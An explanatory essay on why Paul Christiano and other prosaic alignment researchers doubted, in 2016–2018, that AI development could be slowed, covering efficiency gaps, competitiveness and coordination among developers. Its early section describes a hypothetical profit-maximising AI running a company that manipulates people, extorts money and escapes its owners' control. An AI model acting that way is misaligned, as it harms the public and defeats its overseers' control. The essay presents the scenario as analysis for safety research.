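# Why prosaic alignment researchers doubted that AI development could be slowed, 2016–2018

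## What did prosaic alignment researchers believe about slowing AI?

Prosaic alignment is a line of AI safety research. Its researchers assume that the first AI as generally capable as a human may come from existing machine-learning methods, run with much more computing power and data, and they look for ways to make such an AI try to do what its operators want. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who was at UC Berkeley in 2016 and at the AI laboratory OpenAI by mid-2017, named the approach in November 2016 and wrote most of its early literature, largely as blog posts.

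Christiano did not want safety to depend on slowing AI down, though that might be a reasonable aim for someone who fears that powerful AI will arrive before anyone can align it. Slowing can mean any deliberate restraint, such as delaying research, capping what systems can do, or forbidding the use of unsafe ones. This takes coordination, meaning that developers or states agree, formally or informally, to limit the AI they build or use, and then keep the agreement. A developer who broke the agreement could gain by it, so Christiano looked for alignment methods that put developers at so little disadvantage that nobody would be tempted to do without them.

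Christiano expressed this doubt more guardedly than some people still do. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) reported the common wisdom that coordinating not to build more dangerous AI is incredibly hard, and then questioned it.

### Prosaic AGI and the alignment problem

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. Christiano called AGI "prosaic" if it could replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. In 2016, he thought researchers could already write a program that might reach superhuman performance, given enough computing power and tuning. They could not write an equivalent program for alignment, because nobody knew how to turn the existing research proposals into code, or even which experiments to run first.

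He put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against the possibility, and thirty years of AI research had shown learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation doing surprisingly well against approaches that depend on understanding how to think. He added that somebody forced in 1990 to write down a concrete way AGI might work could easily have put 10–20% of their probability on this same family of methods. His 10% was a judgement rather than a calculated forecast, and only a lower bound, but that was roughly enough to argue that the possibility deserved work straight away. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years.

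If AGI required a deep new theory of intelligence, that theory might also help people align it. But the builders of prosaic AGI could finish it knowing hardly more about alignment than when they began. The world would then have very powerful AI and no way to align it until researchers finished the missing work. The 2016 discussion of restraint is mostly about what people would do in the meantime.

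Christiano uses "alignment" narrowly. In April 2018 he defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its competence, so an assistant who mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned. Before 2017 Christiano usually wrote of "AI control", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. That term is slightly broader because it also covers measures such as locking an AI with the wrong aims in a secure box.

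To show what could go wrong without alignment, Christiano imagined a company managed entirely by an AI that maximises its profit. He expected developers to train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to score well on a numerical reward. Profit is easy to turn into a reward, unlike "what the shareholders would want on reflection". The company might make cheaper widgets, but it might also influence government policy, manipulate people and extort money. The shareholders could still capture the value it created as long as they controlled its hardware and reward signal, and the public would probably benefit as long as ordinary law could govern it. Christiano expected both conditions to fail as AI improved and such companies grew much more powerful than their owners or the police.

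### Who held the view

The group was tiny, and its best-known joint statement was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), which listed five research problems that machine-learning researchers could start on at once. Of the six researchers who wrote it, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley. The paper covered accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by badly designed systems. It illustrated these with an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to finish faster, or covers up a mess instead of removing it.

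A year later, OpenAI had about 55 people, and only Amodei and Christiano were on its safety team, with a third member due within weeks. Amodei gave these figures in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

Among prosaic alignment researchers, Christiano wrote almost everything on record about whether developers could agree to hold back. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," which he co-wrote with Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Schulman and Mané, expresses strong support for policy work, then sets it aside to concentrate on accidents. Its abstract, introduction and overview of the problems don't mention races between developers, agreements or slowing. Co-writing the paper is not evidence of whether Schulman or Olah shared Christiano's view of coordination. Olah, Steinhardt, Schulman and Mané appear to have published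 nothing on the question in these years.

Amodei is the exception, and his position differed somewhat from Christiano's. When Wiblin asked whether worry about the risks might delay something useful, Amodei replied that he did not think of his work as slowing AI progress, or at least was not trying to slow it, and that if anything it might speed progress up a little. In that answer he described his own intentions but did not say whether slowing AI would be possible or good.

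Later in the interview, Wiblin asked whether it would be better or worse if AI came sooner. Amodei found it hard to say. Considering safety alone, he thought more time was always good, but some of the hardest safety problems might not be solvable until the last couple of years before AGI, in which case delay "just delays the crunch period". He also wanted AGI to arrive in a stable political environment with reasonable leaders. A couple of years earlier, he had seen this as a reason to favor an early arrival. By mid-2017, with political instability in the West and North Korea developing intercontinental missiles, he was no longer sure whether it favored an earlier or later one. He saw the pace of AI as determined by the whole field, and he preferred to work on variables he had some control over.

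One of those variables was cooperation between laboratories. Amodei had known some of the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, for a while, and their organisations had just published a joint safety paper, partly to get used to working together. He thought such friendships made conflict less likely. He did not know whether this approach would scale to many organisations, including latecomers who joined once they saw how powerful AI was. He hoped it would, but said it was "not an easy thing".

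Amodei's argument was different from Christiano's. He doubted that delay would help much or that he personally could bring it about, and he was mildly hopeful about cooperation. But he shared the worry about scaling. Earlier the same month he had talked to the blogger Jeff Kaufman, whose summary, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), records his view that the risk is much higher if AGI needs only extensions of current methods and a lot of scaling, because researchers then have less time to make balanced progress. He proposed pushing research on specifying goals so that it kept up with the rest of machine learning, and Kaufman's summary doesn't mention slowing the rest down.

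When people say that prosaic alignment researchers doubted AI could be slowed, they mostly mean one prolific writer, plus a colleague who considered the field's pace beyond his control.

### What kind of slowing?

Christiano's November 2016 discussion assumes that somebody has already built prosaic AGI. He wrote that people could respond cautiously by not letting powerful systems act autonomously, or by handicapping them enough to keep effective control. A handicapped system is one its makers deliberately keep weaker or less independent than it could be. In his scenario, everyone agrees to deploy only handicapped systems, and the trouble begins when some actors find they can profit by skimping on the handicaps.

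That is close to an outright ban on unsafe AI. Christiano compared AI in this situation to nuclear weapons and other destructive technologies, where safety requires that nobody, or almost nobody, use the dangerous technology. Five days earlier, Christiano (2016) had considered this wider class of problem in *Handling destructive technology* and concluded that solving AI control only delays the need for global coordination, though he still thought AI control was worth solving.

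The 2016 texts contain little about delaying the research itself. Christiano came closest when he suggested that AI researchers would probably need strong evidence that alignment was infeasible for prosaic AGI before they would move seriously to a different approach, or start talking seriously about the coordination they would need. That would be a change of direction in response to bad news, not a general pause. In a 2018 interview, he discussed pace and traced the problem to the fact that no one can risk going slowly while others are going fast. Amodei's answers to Wiblin are a better source for views on delay itself.

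Christiano's 2016 reasoning about violators is a fairly direct argument against relying on deployment limits or bans. A ban on unsafe AI has to bind nearly everyone until somebody solves alignment, and a few violators might be enough to defeat it. A delay in research can be partial and temporary and still give safety researchers an extra year, though Amodei questioned whether that year would be useful to them. Christiano would have needed further steps to argue that trying to delay research is pointless, and he did not supply them in 2016.

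### How strong was the doubt?

Prosaic alignment researchers' doubt that AI could be slowed was weaker than its reputation might suggest. Christiano thought that if prosaic AGI arrived before alignment was solved, the world could probably handle it, but with "a significant risk of trouble" and an unreasonably high chance of a really bad outcome. He expected humanity to need a reliable way of coping with situations like this in the long run, but didn't think it had one yet.

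He also listed what would make the situation especially risky:

- AI progress is surprisingly rapid.
- The alignment problem proves surprisingly difficult.
- The political situation is tense or dysfunctional.
- Other things are going wrong at the same time.
- AI development is fragmented.
- There is a large "hardware overhang", a stock of existing computers big enough for developers to scale up a new AI method at once.

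Christiano did not explain the individual items, but the reasons for most of them are easy to infer. Rapid progress leaves little time to negotiate, and a hardware overhang leaves even less, since a violator would not have to wait for new chips. If alignment is harder, restraint has to last longer. Fragmentation adds parties to any deal. The list ends with "and so on", so he evidently did not consider it complete. It also implies that he would have worried less if progress were slow, there were only a handful of developers, politics were calm and there was no spare hardware.

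Although the situation would probably turn out fine, Christiano objected strongly to it because of the stakes. He believed there were relatively few plausible ways for humanity to damage its future permanently, and that this was one of them, so even a modest probability was intolerable. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because he never put a number on "significant". This matters because an agreement to hold back would look like a decent though imperfect safeguard if the probability were 2%, but hardly a safeguard at all if it were 40%.

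Christiano's other remarks from the period support this view. In an online discussion soon after the November posts, another researcher proposed working directly on the coordination problem. Christiano called this a good project, said he would like to see more people working on it, and apologised in case he had seemed dismissive in the past. He even thought that a sufficiently persuasive and accomplished person could probably get AI researchers at that time to coordinate around restricting access to AI if it proved dangerous, which is a striking belief for a supposed pessimist. But this was a conditional commitment by researchers only, and it doesn't show that companies and governments would honour one when large profits were at stake. In the 2018 interview he said he was very uncertain how feasible it would be to reach agreements that prevent a race to the bottom on safety.

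He claimed that coordination is unreliable, not that it is impossible, and he assumed people would have to rely on it if alignment failed.

Christiano's 2016 post only briefly explains why an agreement might break down, so assessing the doubt requires spelling out the possible reasons. There are five main ones. AI may have too many developers to bring into one agreement, and the computing power they need may be too widely spread for anyone to control. The technology may be so valuable that nobody will forgo it. Outsiders may be unable to verify that a developer is keeping to agreed limits, and existing institutions may be too weak to enforce them. Christiano lists fragmented development and dysfunctional politics among the conditions that would make matters worse, and he notes that whoever breaks an agreement gains economically. His list also includes hardware overhang, which concerns how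 much computing power exists rather than how widely it is spread, but it does not include verification.

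## Why would one careful developer not be enough?

A developer who keeps an AI system weak, or pays people to watch over it, bears the whole cost of that caution, while other developers can still build the stronger system. If the stronger system earns more, its owners have more to spend on the next one, and the careful developer's share of the world's AI shrinks. This is the core of Christiano's argument, which holds even if most developers are careful and well-meaning.

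In his November 2016 post on prosaic AGI, Christiano wrote that people might break an agreement to handicap AI systems for a reason other than profit, since some would prefer a world dominated by AI agents to one dominated by humans. Making violations unprofitable would therefore not deter everyone. The temptation to break the agreement grows as the systems become more powerful. He concluded that even a few defectors, who break or stay outside an agreement and gain by it, might rapidly overtake the honest majority.

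Christiano (2017) argued in *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from January of that year, that researchers should take whatever kind of AI works and try to build an aligned version that is nearly as efficient. If they can't, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned AI gains influence. The world then faces a legal and political problem whose difficulty "depends on how close we got". Governments would have a fairly easy job if the aligned system were almost as good as its unaligned rival, but a terrible one if it cost ten times as much.

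### Efficiency and safety

Christiano had already tried to quantify this in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an undated essay, probably from 2015, on the website Arbital. He called a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as anything else people could build with the available technology. A safe system applies its efforts as its users would want, and in particular leaves them in control of most of the money and influence it acquires.

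Efficiency and safety both come in degrees. A system's efficiency is the cost of the cheapest system able to do the same task, divided by the system's own cost, so a system that costs twice as much as necessary is 50% efficient. Its safety is the fraction of its output that the user can expect to capture. The rest goes to whatever else the system is pursuing. The efficiency gap is the difference in efficiency between the best safe system and the best unsafe one.

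In Christiano's simple model, output rises in proportion to efficiency, and part of it serves the owner while the rest serves the system's other goals. To use invented numbers, suppose the most efficient system produces 100 units but diverts 30 of them to ends its owner never chose. A perfectly safe system that is half as efficient produces 50 units, all for the owner. The unsafe system leaves the owner with 70, so an owner who cares only about returns will pick it. If most owners do the same, a substantial part of the world's output will go to purposes that nobody chose.

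Christiano compared this to an employer who gets more work out of an agent by giving the agent a larger share of the gains. He didn't want people to take the comparison too seriously, and he thought many unsafe systems might not fit the model. Many futurists expect a system to be either almost entirely safe or almost entirely unsafe. The model can fit this view if the fraction stands for a probability.

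Owners might also choose an unsafe system because they share its goals, or because somebody who shares its goals is paying them to use it.

The gap can grow as AI gets cheaper, because safety measures that rely on human labour become relatively more expensive. Suppose an AI does a task for $90 and a human check adds $10, or about 11%. If the AI's cost falls to $1 and the check still costs $10, the checked version costs eleven times as much as the unchecked one. Christiano therefore thought that, in the long run, efficient systems would have to use almost no human labour.

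Speed can cause the same trouble. In a second essay on Arbital, also called *Scalable AI control*, Christiano imagined a car that learns to drive by copying people. A human takes hundreds of milliseconds to react when the car in front brakes, and a faithful copy includes that delay. Better learning algorithms only make the copy more exact. A car trained to arrive quickly and smoothly without crashing isn't limited to human reaction times, so the imitator falls further behind it as AI improves.

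### How an efficiency gap compounds

If unsafe systems are much more efficient than safe ones, resources invested in them grow faster than resources invested safely, and humanity's share of influence gradually declines. Christiano estimated that in the present world a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply the relative influence of unsafe investment by 30 to 1,000 every decade, depending on whether one multiplies average economic growth or the usual rate of return on capital by ten.

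He did not show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. If unsafe investments grow at ten times the ordinary rate, the factor of 30 corresponds to ordinary growth of just under 4% a year, and the factor of 1,000 to just under 8%. The first is a plausible rate of world economic growth, and the second a plausible rate for a good return on capital. Unsafe investors who started with a thousandth of the world's resources would hold about 3% after ten years on the lower estimate and half on the higher one.

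A small formula, again a reconstruction and not something Christiano wrote down, shows how strongly the result depends on the gap. Let *s* be the unsafe share of the economy at the start, and let the safe part grow by a factor *G* over some period. If the unsafe part's growth rate is (1 + *g*) times as high, it grows by a factor of *G* to the power (1 + *g*) over the same period. Dividing the unsafe part by the total and cancelling one factor of *G* gives the new unsafe share:

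$$\frac{s\,G^{g}}{s\,G^{g} + 1 - s}$$

The table starts with an unsafe share of 10%.

| Growth rate of the unsafe part | Unsafe share once the safe part has doubled | Unsafe share once the safe part has grown 1,000-fold | Growth of the safe part before the unsafe share reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% higher (*g* = 0.01) | 10.1% | 10.6% | about 10^95-fold |
| 10% higher (*g* = 0.1) | 10.6% | 18% | 3.5 billion-fold |
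| Twice as high (*g* = 1) | 18% | 99% | 9-fold |
| Ten times as high (*g* = 9) | 98% | over 99.9% | 1.28-fold |

If the safe economy grows by 4% a year and the unsafe economy grows ten times as fast, the unsafe share reaches half in about six years. This takes 56 years if the unsafe economy grows twice as fast, and more than five centuries if it grows 10% faster.

The first row agrees with a figure Christiano gave in an online discussion from about 2015. He wrote that if a tenth of the world started out malicious and had a 1% advantage, about 11% would be malicious by the time the economy had grown a thousandfold. He compared that to all the growth between the year 0 and 2015. With an advantage that small, people could "basically wait it out", because the AI situation would surely have changed by then.

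The model is crude, and it errs in both directions. It treats a productivity advantage as a permanently higher growth rate, which assumes that unsafe businesses never run short of customers, energy or land. A factory ten times as productive as its rivals stops growing ten times as fast once it has taken the market, so the 98% is probably too high for a single doubling. But the model also assumes that careful developers stay careful. In practice, some would see what their rivals were earning and copy them, so the shift to unsafe AI would happen faster.

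Christiano added that a strong social response could thwart the basic economic dynamic. How strong it would need to be depends on how much of the world's work unsafe systems already do. In December 2021, Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, asked him why misaligned AI would be much worse than a really bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison was not bad, but he was imagining a world where machines do virtually all the important cognitive work, as if there were ten bad employees for every human. He thought social arrangements might still thwart the machines' goals, but people would have put themselves in a very bad position.

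### How large a gap could society handle?

Christiano thought there was a good chance society could handle a 10% gap between safe and unsafe systems, but pretty unlikely that it could handle a tenfold gap.

Christiano used "handle" to cover a very broad category of what he called social solutions. AI researchers might agree to develop and distribute safe systems first. States might restrict unsafe AI, or even seize the resources it controlled. Or a single safety-conscious project might get so far ahead that it could use safe but inefficient AI and still keep its lead. He was sceptical of most of these, especially the draconian measures that a very large gap would require.

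He had more faith in informal pressure. Engineers generally prefer to work for projects that they think do some good, so unsafe projects would find it a little harder to hire, and the best safe systems would be a little better. He expected this to make up for a small efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI, perhaps without any treaty. If unsafe AI were only modestly more efficient, action by the most efficient jurisdictions might be enough, since regulators would only have to hinder unsafe projects very slightly. If it were many times more efficient, he would be surprised if international politics blocked it, and he pointed to the record on nuclear disarmament.

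A bigger gap therefore strengthens the incentive to defect, shortens the time available to reach an agreement, raises the proportion of developers who must comply, and makes failure worse. Perfect coordination would in principle solve the problem at any gap, because no resources would go into unsafe systems, but when the gap is large, coordination has to be nearly perfect to work.

Christiano used these judgements to decide where technical research would be most useful. A safe system that is 10% efficient faces a tenfold gap, while one that is 90% efficient faces a gap of about 11%. Research that moves the world from the first to the second turns a probable failure into a probable success. Going from 1% to 10% efficiency is about as large an improvement proportionally, but society probably still can't handle the gap that remains. Going from 90% to 100% adds little, because social measures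 have a good chance of covering the difference.

The 10% and tenfold figures are guesses, and they are far apart. A safe system might well cost twice as much as an unsafe one, and Christiano gave no estimate for that case. In the reconstructed model, a twofold gap leaves decades to respond. That is enough time to pass ordinary legislation, but also enough for the unsafe industry to become rich and politically powerful.

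### The competitiveness requirement

In February 2017 Christiano turned this reasoning into a standard for alignment research. He wanted methods that were secure even in the worst case and scalable, so that they would keep working as the underlying learning algorithms grew more powerful. He also wanted them to be competitive. He pointed out that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI, since one can always build a spreadsheet instead, and that the only question is how much one has to give up.

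Ideally, developers would give up nothing by aligning an AI, and it would match the best AI that people could build by any means. They wouldn't need extra engineering for each new field, or much more data and computing power, and they could use whatever techniques they liked. Christiano would also count a method as a success if the share of resources going to alignment research and running overhead fell towards zero as AI became more powerful.

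For example, if the overhead grew with the square root of the budget, a project spending $100 million would spend $10 million on alignment, or 10%. A project spending $10 billion would spend $100 million, or 1%. In the model above, an overhead that shrinks like this makes a large difference. Suppose the unsafe part of the economy begins with a 10% higher growth rate, and this advantage falls with the square root of the safe economy's size. The unsafe share then creeps from 10% to about 12% and stays there however long growth continues. With a constant 10% advantage, it eventually takes over. (An advantage that shrank much more slowly might not have this ceiling.)

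Christiano sometimes set a looser standard. In the longer Arbital essay on scalable control, he wrote that a technique would "seem great" if it made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or needed a constant amount of work for each new problem. A permanent 1% overhead fails the stricter 2017 test, but by the compounding argument it would make little difference.

Christiano gave two reasons for insisting that alignment methods be competitive. The better-known one is that a developer who adopts an uncompetitive method alone will fall behind. If alignment makes systems less efficient, then by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. The governance researchers Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled this situation as a race. Regulation might prevent it, but Christiano called enforcing such rules domestically "a huge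 headache" and thought the international problem was worse, because a cautious country could fall behind a less prudent one. He expected that society would eventually have to accept some loss of efficiency for the sake of alignment. A larger loss would make coordination harder, so he wanted researchers to keep it as small as possible.

Christiano's other reason for wanting competitive methods was that researchers can fairly easily tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but find it very hard to predict how uncompetitive an uncompetitive one will be. If a proposal forbids a technique, developers may lose almost nothing, or they may lose the basis for all later progress. Researchers looking decades ahead can easily persuade themselves that the loss will be tolerable, and Christiano thought a strict standard would guard against this. A method that works with every technique researchers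 can foresee is also more likely to work with those they can't. So even someone confident that developers could coordinate would have some reason to want competitive methods.

Christiano's requirements may be too strict. When his post reappeared on a forum, a commenter argued that they were very difficult to satisfy and did not seem strictly necessary for a good outcome. Researchers could spend years trying to meet them without either succeeding or proving them impossible. Christiano had anticipated something like this. He saw no fundamental obstacle yet, and thought that if one turned up, understanding it in detail would be valuable.

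In the Arbital essay, he guessed that AI control would need no special effort, because people would be good at getting AI to do what they wanted by the time they were good at getting it to do anything. He still worked on the harder cases to make trouble less likely.

Later researchers kept the competitiveness requirement and refined it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) divides it into training competitiveness, which concerns the process of producing an AI, and performance competitiveness, which concerns whether the finished AI can do what people want advanced AI for. A car that copies human drivers might be cheap to train and still perform too poorly to compete.

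Many researchers now call the added burden of aligning a system a "safety tax" or "alignment tax". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) repeats the argument that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement and barely reduces general capabilities. Its method adds synthetic data to a model's existing training mix, needs no new algorithm, and appears to affect general capabilities only marginally. This is some evidence that particular safety measures can add little burden, but it doesn't settle how large the burden would be for systems far more capable than people, which is what Christiano worried about.

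### Can a 1% gap decide a whole market?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, had pressed Christiano on small gaps in the online discussion of about 2015, which concerned a design in which an AI acts as its human overseer would approve. Dai asked what would happen if less cautious people used the same design and approved riskier things. Christiano guessed that the riskier policy would be "maybe" 1% cheaper, and probably less.

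Dai thought 1% was far too low. If the AI invents an improvement to itself, an incautious overseer can switch it on at once, but a cautious one will want an explanation, in terms a human can follow, of why it is safe. Producing that explanation could easily take more effort than the invention did. Christiano replied that the overseer need only ask for an explanation occasionally. If explaining takes 100 times as much effort as the work, but the overseer asks only once in every 10,000 cases, the explanations add 1% to the average effort. Dai was not convinced, because the AI would still have to work out what the overseer would say in all the other cases.

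Dai's other objection applies even if the gap really is 1%. In many industries, the difference between the best and the second best is already the difference between profit and loss. AI makes this worse because software can be copied. In most fields, no one would have a reason to hire a 99% efficient AI when they could hire another copy of the 100% efficient one. The safe developer would then lose the whole market, so the slow drift from 10% to 11% would not occur.

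Christiano had already noticed that 1% more productivity can bring much more than 1% more profit. He admitted that, without this problem, waiting would be an almost completely satisfactory answer for a gap of 1%, or even 5%. So he relied on measures that would cancel the unsafe projects' advantage:

- Governments could levy a very small tax and spend the money in ways that favour safe projects even slightly.
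- Regulators could make everyone bear most of the cost of safety, for instance by requiring a minimum of human involvement.
- Safe projects could use their economies of scale, and honest people could trade with unsafe projects on worse terms.
- Designers could build the technology so that it is awkward to use without oversight.

Projects might move to more permissive jurisdictions or a black market, but Christiano thought such projects would probably be small and therefore inefficient. He also argued that an unsafe firm with a 1% advantage could capture a market only if it traded widely with the rest of the world, which would make it much easier to regulate than a firm working in secret. These arguments hold only if outsiders can tell safe projects from unsafe ones, which Dai doubted.

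Simple arithmetic supports Christiano on the size of the task. If a safe AI does a job for $100 and an unsafe one does it for $99, the unsafe developer can undercut its rival and take every sale, as Dai feared. A tax of about 1% on the unsafe AI removes that advantage, and evading it saves only $1 per job. If the unsafe AI does the job for $10, the tax has to be 900%, and evading it saves $90 per job.

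Dai also pointed out that someone could copy the AI, edit its configuration to remove the oversight, and carry on. Christiano called this a strawman. He agreed that people can subvert any form of oversight, but said that doing so usually costs them something, and that it didn't seem hard to raise that cost to 1%. He suspected that their real disagreement was about how large the gap would be. He described his list of measures as "unusually wild speculation", but still thought that the majority could very likely win if it cared enough, and that small gaps would more likely than not turn out fine.

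Dai's point about markets weakens the efficiency argument, which, based on compounding alone, suggests that a small gap is harmless even if nobody acts. If the cheapest AI takes the whole market, somebody has to tax or regulate unsafe systems however small the gap is, unless alignment adds no cost at all. Coordination would then still be necessary, though competitive alignment would make it much easier.

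### How much safety can a leading developer afford?

A careful developer might still succeed alone by being far enough ahead. In *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk* (February 2019), Rose asked how the plan of building an aligned AGI could survive competition. By analogy, someone worried about dangerous cars could found a company and engineer a much safer car, but the effort would be wasted if few people bought it.

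Christiano replied the following month that buyers care somewhat about safety, legislators may be willing to regulate, and the number of developers is limited. If the moral case were clear and the costs low, the leading firms might all invest in safety. But concern would not produce a safe car if nobody knew how to build one. He added that if the leaders in a field were willing to spend on safety, the world might survive a shortfall in competitiveness "in line with the size of their lead", though he expected the real situation to be messier.

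A developer whose best AI is 20% more efficient than the runner-up's could give up about a sixth of that efficiency and still match the runner-up. A safety method that doubled its costs would put it behind. The developer would also have to keep its lead until somebody found a method that was both safe and efficient, while the runner-up could put all its resources into catching up.

In a postscript to the Arbital essay on technical and social approaches, Christiano considered a different case, in which AI goes from negligible to radically superhuman in days or weeks while everyone else carries on at the usual pace. The first developer might then take over the world before anybody caught up. If its AI were ten times less efficient, this would take ten weeks instead of one, which would matter only if a competitor were right behind. With progress this fast, even very inefficient safe AI might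 be enough, and research that raised its efficiency from 0.001% to 10% would become much more valuable.

Christiano didn't think AI was very likely to advance so suddenly that one project would gain a decisive lead. He was also somewhat sceptical that an early project could take over the world, or that this would be desirable. If progress is more gradual, the leader's advantage is modest and temporary, and several developers may be so close together that a very cautious one would fall behind unless the others were cautious too.

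## Were there too many developers, and was computing power too widely spread?

An agreement to slow down has to include every developer that could catch up with a careful leader, and each additional developer might refuse to join, or join and cheat.

In the 2018 interview, Wiblin asked Christiano whether new money should go to existing research organisations or to new ones. Christiano replied that agreement and regulation become harder as the number of AI developers grows, so other things being equal he would rather not have more of them. He thought people who cared about alignment should start a new AI project only if they had a very significant reason, but he was relaxed about new groups that worked on alignment alone. He mildly preferred a few well-meaning developers to many whose motives were uncertain, and called this "not a huge deal".

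Arithmetic suggests he could have put it more strongly. Suppose every developer has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep it is then 86% with three developers, 60% with ten, and only 8% with fifty. But real developers watch each other, so one open violation might end the agreement, and a long record of compliance might make the next violation less likely.

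Developers also differ in how much harm they can do by leaving a treaty. Others need not respond if a start-up with a hundred chips leaves, but they must if a laboratory with a hundred thousand does. The number of developers that matter therefore depends on how much computing power dangerous AI needs and who has that much. This is especially true of prosaic AGI, which by definition uses known methods. If those methods are public, hardware is one of the few resources still scarce, along with skilled staff and data.

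### The 2016 exchange about chip factories

Bostrom had written in 2002 that nobody could fully enforce a ban on a commercially valuable technology, at least if the technology did not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants. In November 2016, an online discussion of Christiano's posts touched on whether AI relies on large plants. His round-up, *My recent posts*, introduced "Handling destructive technology" as an attempt to explain the upside of AI control even if humanity eventually has to build a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single agency that makes the world's most important decisions.

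One reader objected that Christiano was assuming powerful AI would require a mature industrial process that is hard to start from scratch. The reader suggested that anyone with a development environment, the ordinary software for writing and testing code, might be able to create it, in which case the analogy with nuclear weapons would fail. The reader added that a barrier around future technology would give hackers and rival agencies a strong incentive to get through it. According to another comment, it was basically impossible to stop everyone from building unsafe AI unless AI did "incredibly intrusive work all over the place".

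Christiano almost certainly wrote the long reply to that comment, since its writer refers to "my main claims in the post". He asked readers to imagine a world like ours, except that a single agency had exclusive access to all technology invented after 1950. He called this agency a "singleton-lite" and compared its position to a modern state's monopoly on violence. The agency would control all the powerful computers, so nobody else could run an AI. It would also control chip manufacturing, so nobody else could build such computers, and advanced manufacturing and chemical synthesis, so nobody else could set up a chip factory.

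Such an agency would mostly have to guard factories and data centres. It would also have to stop criminals from building a parallel industry, but that would take so many people that the agency could look for groups of hundreds working together, as police forces already do, without watching individuals very closely. Christiano also considered letting everybody keep their powerful computers and using tight surveillance to stop them from doing harm. He thought this might be feasible, with fairly simple AI doing most of the monitoring, but that people would be much better off if nobody had the computers.

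The year 1950 was only an example. Christiano had in mind an agency that would form gradually in the future and control, for instance, all technology invented after 2040.

Several readers were appalled. One said they would rather accept destruction by AI, others brought up Maoist China and the early Soviet Union, and one asked how anyone would remove the agency from power. Christiano answered that he had said people could imagine such a world, not that they should try to create it, and that a democracy can pass and enforce laws without becoming a dictatorship. Someone else pointed out that the world already treats nuclear technology in roughly this way. Regulated power plants supply electricity to civilians, and regulated software companies might similarly use powerful computers if they showed they weren't building AI. The critics asked how well this had worked with North Korea. One commenter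 conceded that controls had kept most, but not all, states from getting nuclear weapons.

That concession is awkward for Christiano, who argued in the same month that even a few violators might overtake the honest majority. A system that lets a handful of states through would fail by that standard. He also imagined an agency that already ruled the world, whereas actual governments would first have to agree to create one, and he doubted that it could be stable without significant progress on AI control. His reply therefore did not show that anyone could restrain AI in practice, but it does show that he regarded powerful computers as large industrial products that a strong enough authority could guard without spying on everyone. People sometimes attribute to prosaic alignment researchers the claim that computing power is too widely spread for anybody to control, but Christiano wrote nearly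 the opposite.

People have continued to raise the readers' objection since the thread. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* expresses concern that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development, and that badly chosen restraint could help authoritarian regimes gain ground. The essay still favours trying hard to make the world capable of restraining AI.

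### Computing power in 2018

On 16 May 2018, eighteen months after the chip-factory exchange, OpenAI published *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated how much computing power, or compute, went into training each of a number of well-known AI systems. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which appeared the next day, attributes *AI and compute* to Amodei and Hernandez. They gave their estimates in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a day.

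Amodei and Hernandez estimated the computing power used to train a system in two ways. If they knew the system's design, they counted the operations needed to run one training example forwards through the network, tripled that to include the backward pass, and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. If they didn't, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, assuming that chips usually achieved a third of their theoretical maximum speed. For AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the chip method gave 0.0058. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend this steep.

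The compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold. At the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, it would have grown only sevenfold. (Later analyses with more systems put the doubling time between 2012 and 2021 at about six months.) Better chips explained part of the growth, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Four of the systems in the analysis show the change of scale:

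| System | Graphics chips | Days of training | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image recognition) | 2 | 5–6 | 0.005–0.006 |
| VGG (image recognition) | 4 | 15 | 0.10–0.12 |
| Xception (image recognition) | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| Neural Architecture Search (automated design of networks) | 800 | 28 | 22–31 |

A student could train AlexNet on a desktop computer, while Neural Architecture Search needed a small data centre. At the top of the range, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero used roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days, an estimate made by multiplying AlexNet's figure by 300,000.

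These figures don't establish how many developers an agreement would have had to include. OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest training runs of 2018 had cost less than $10 million to buy. Thousands of companies, every government and many rich individuals could have afforded that, so it was reasonable in 2018 to worry about too many potential developers. But the trend was towards fewer of them. If the computing power used in the largest runs grows tenfold every year, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, spending has to rise about sevenfold a year. At that rate, the cost of a run goes from $5 million to well over $1 billion in three years, which few organisations can afford.

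OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought growth could continue for several more years. Most of the compute that companies devoted to neural networks went into running finished systems, and they could switch those chips to training. This is an example of the hardware overhang on Christiano's 2016 list, since a company that wanted to break an agreement could stop serving customers for a while and train a much larger model.

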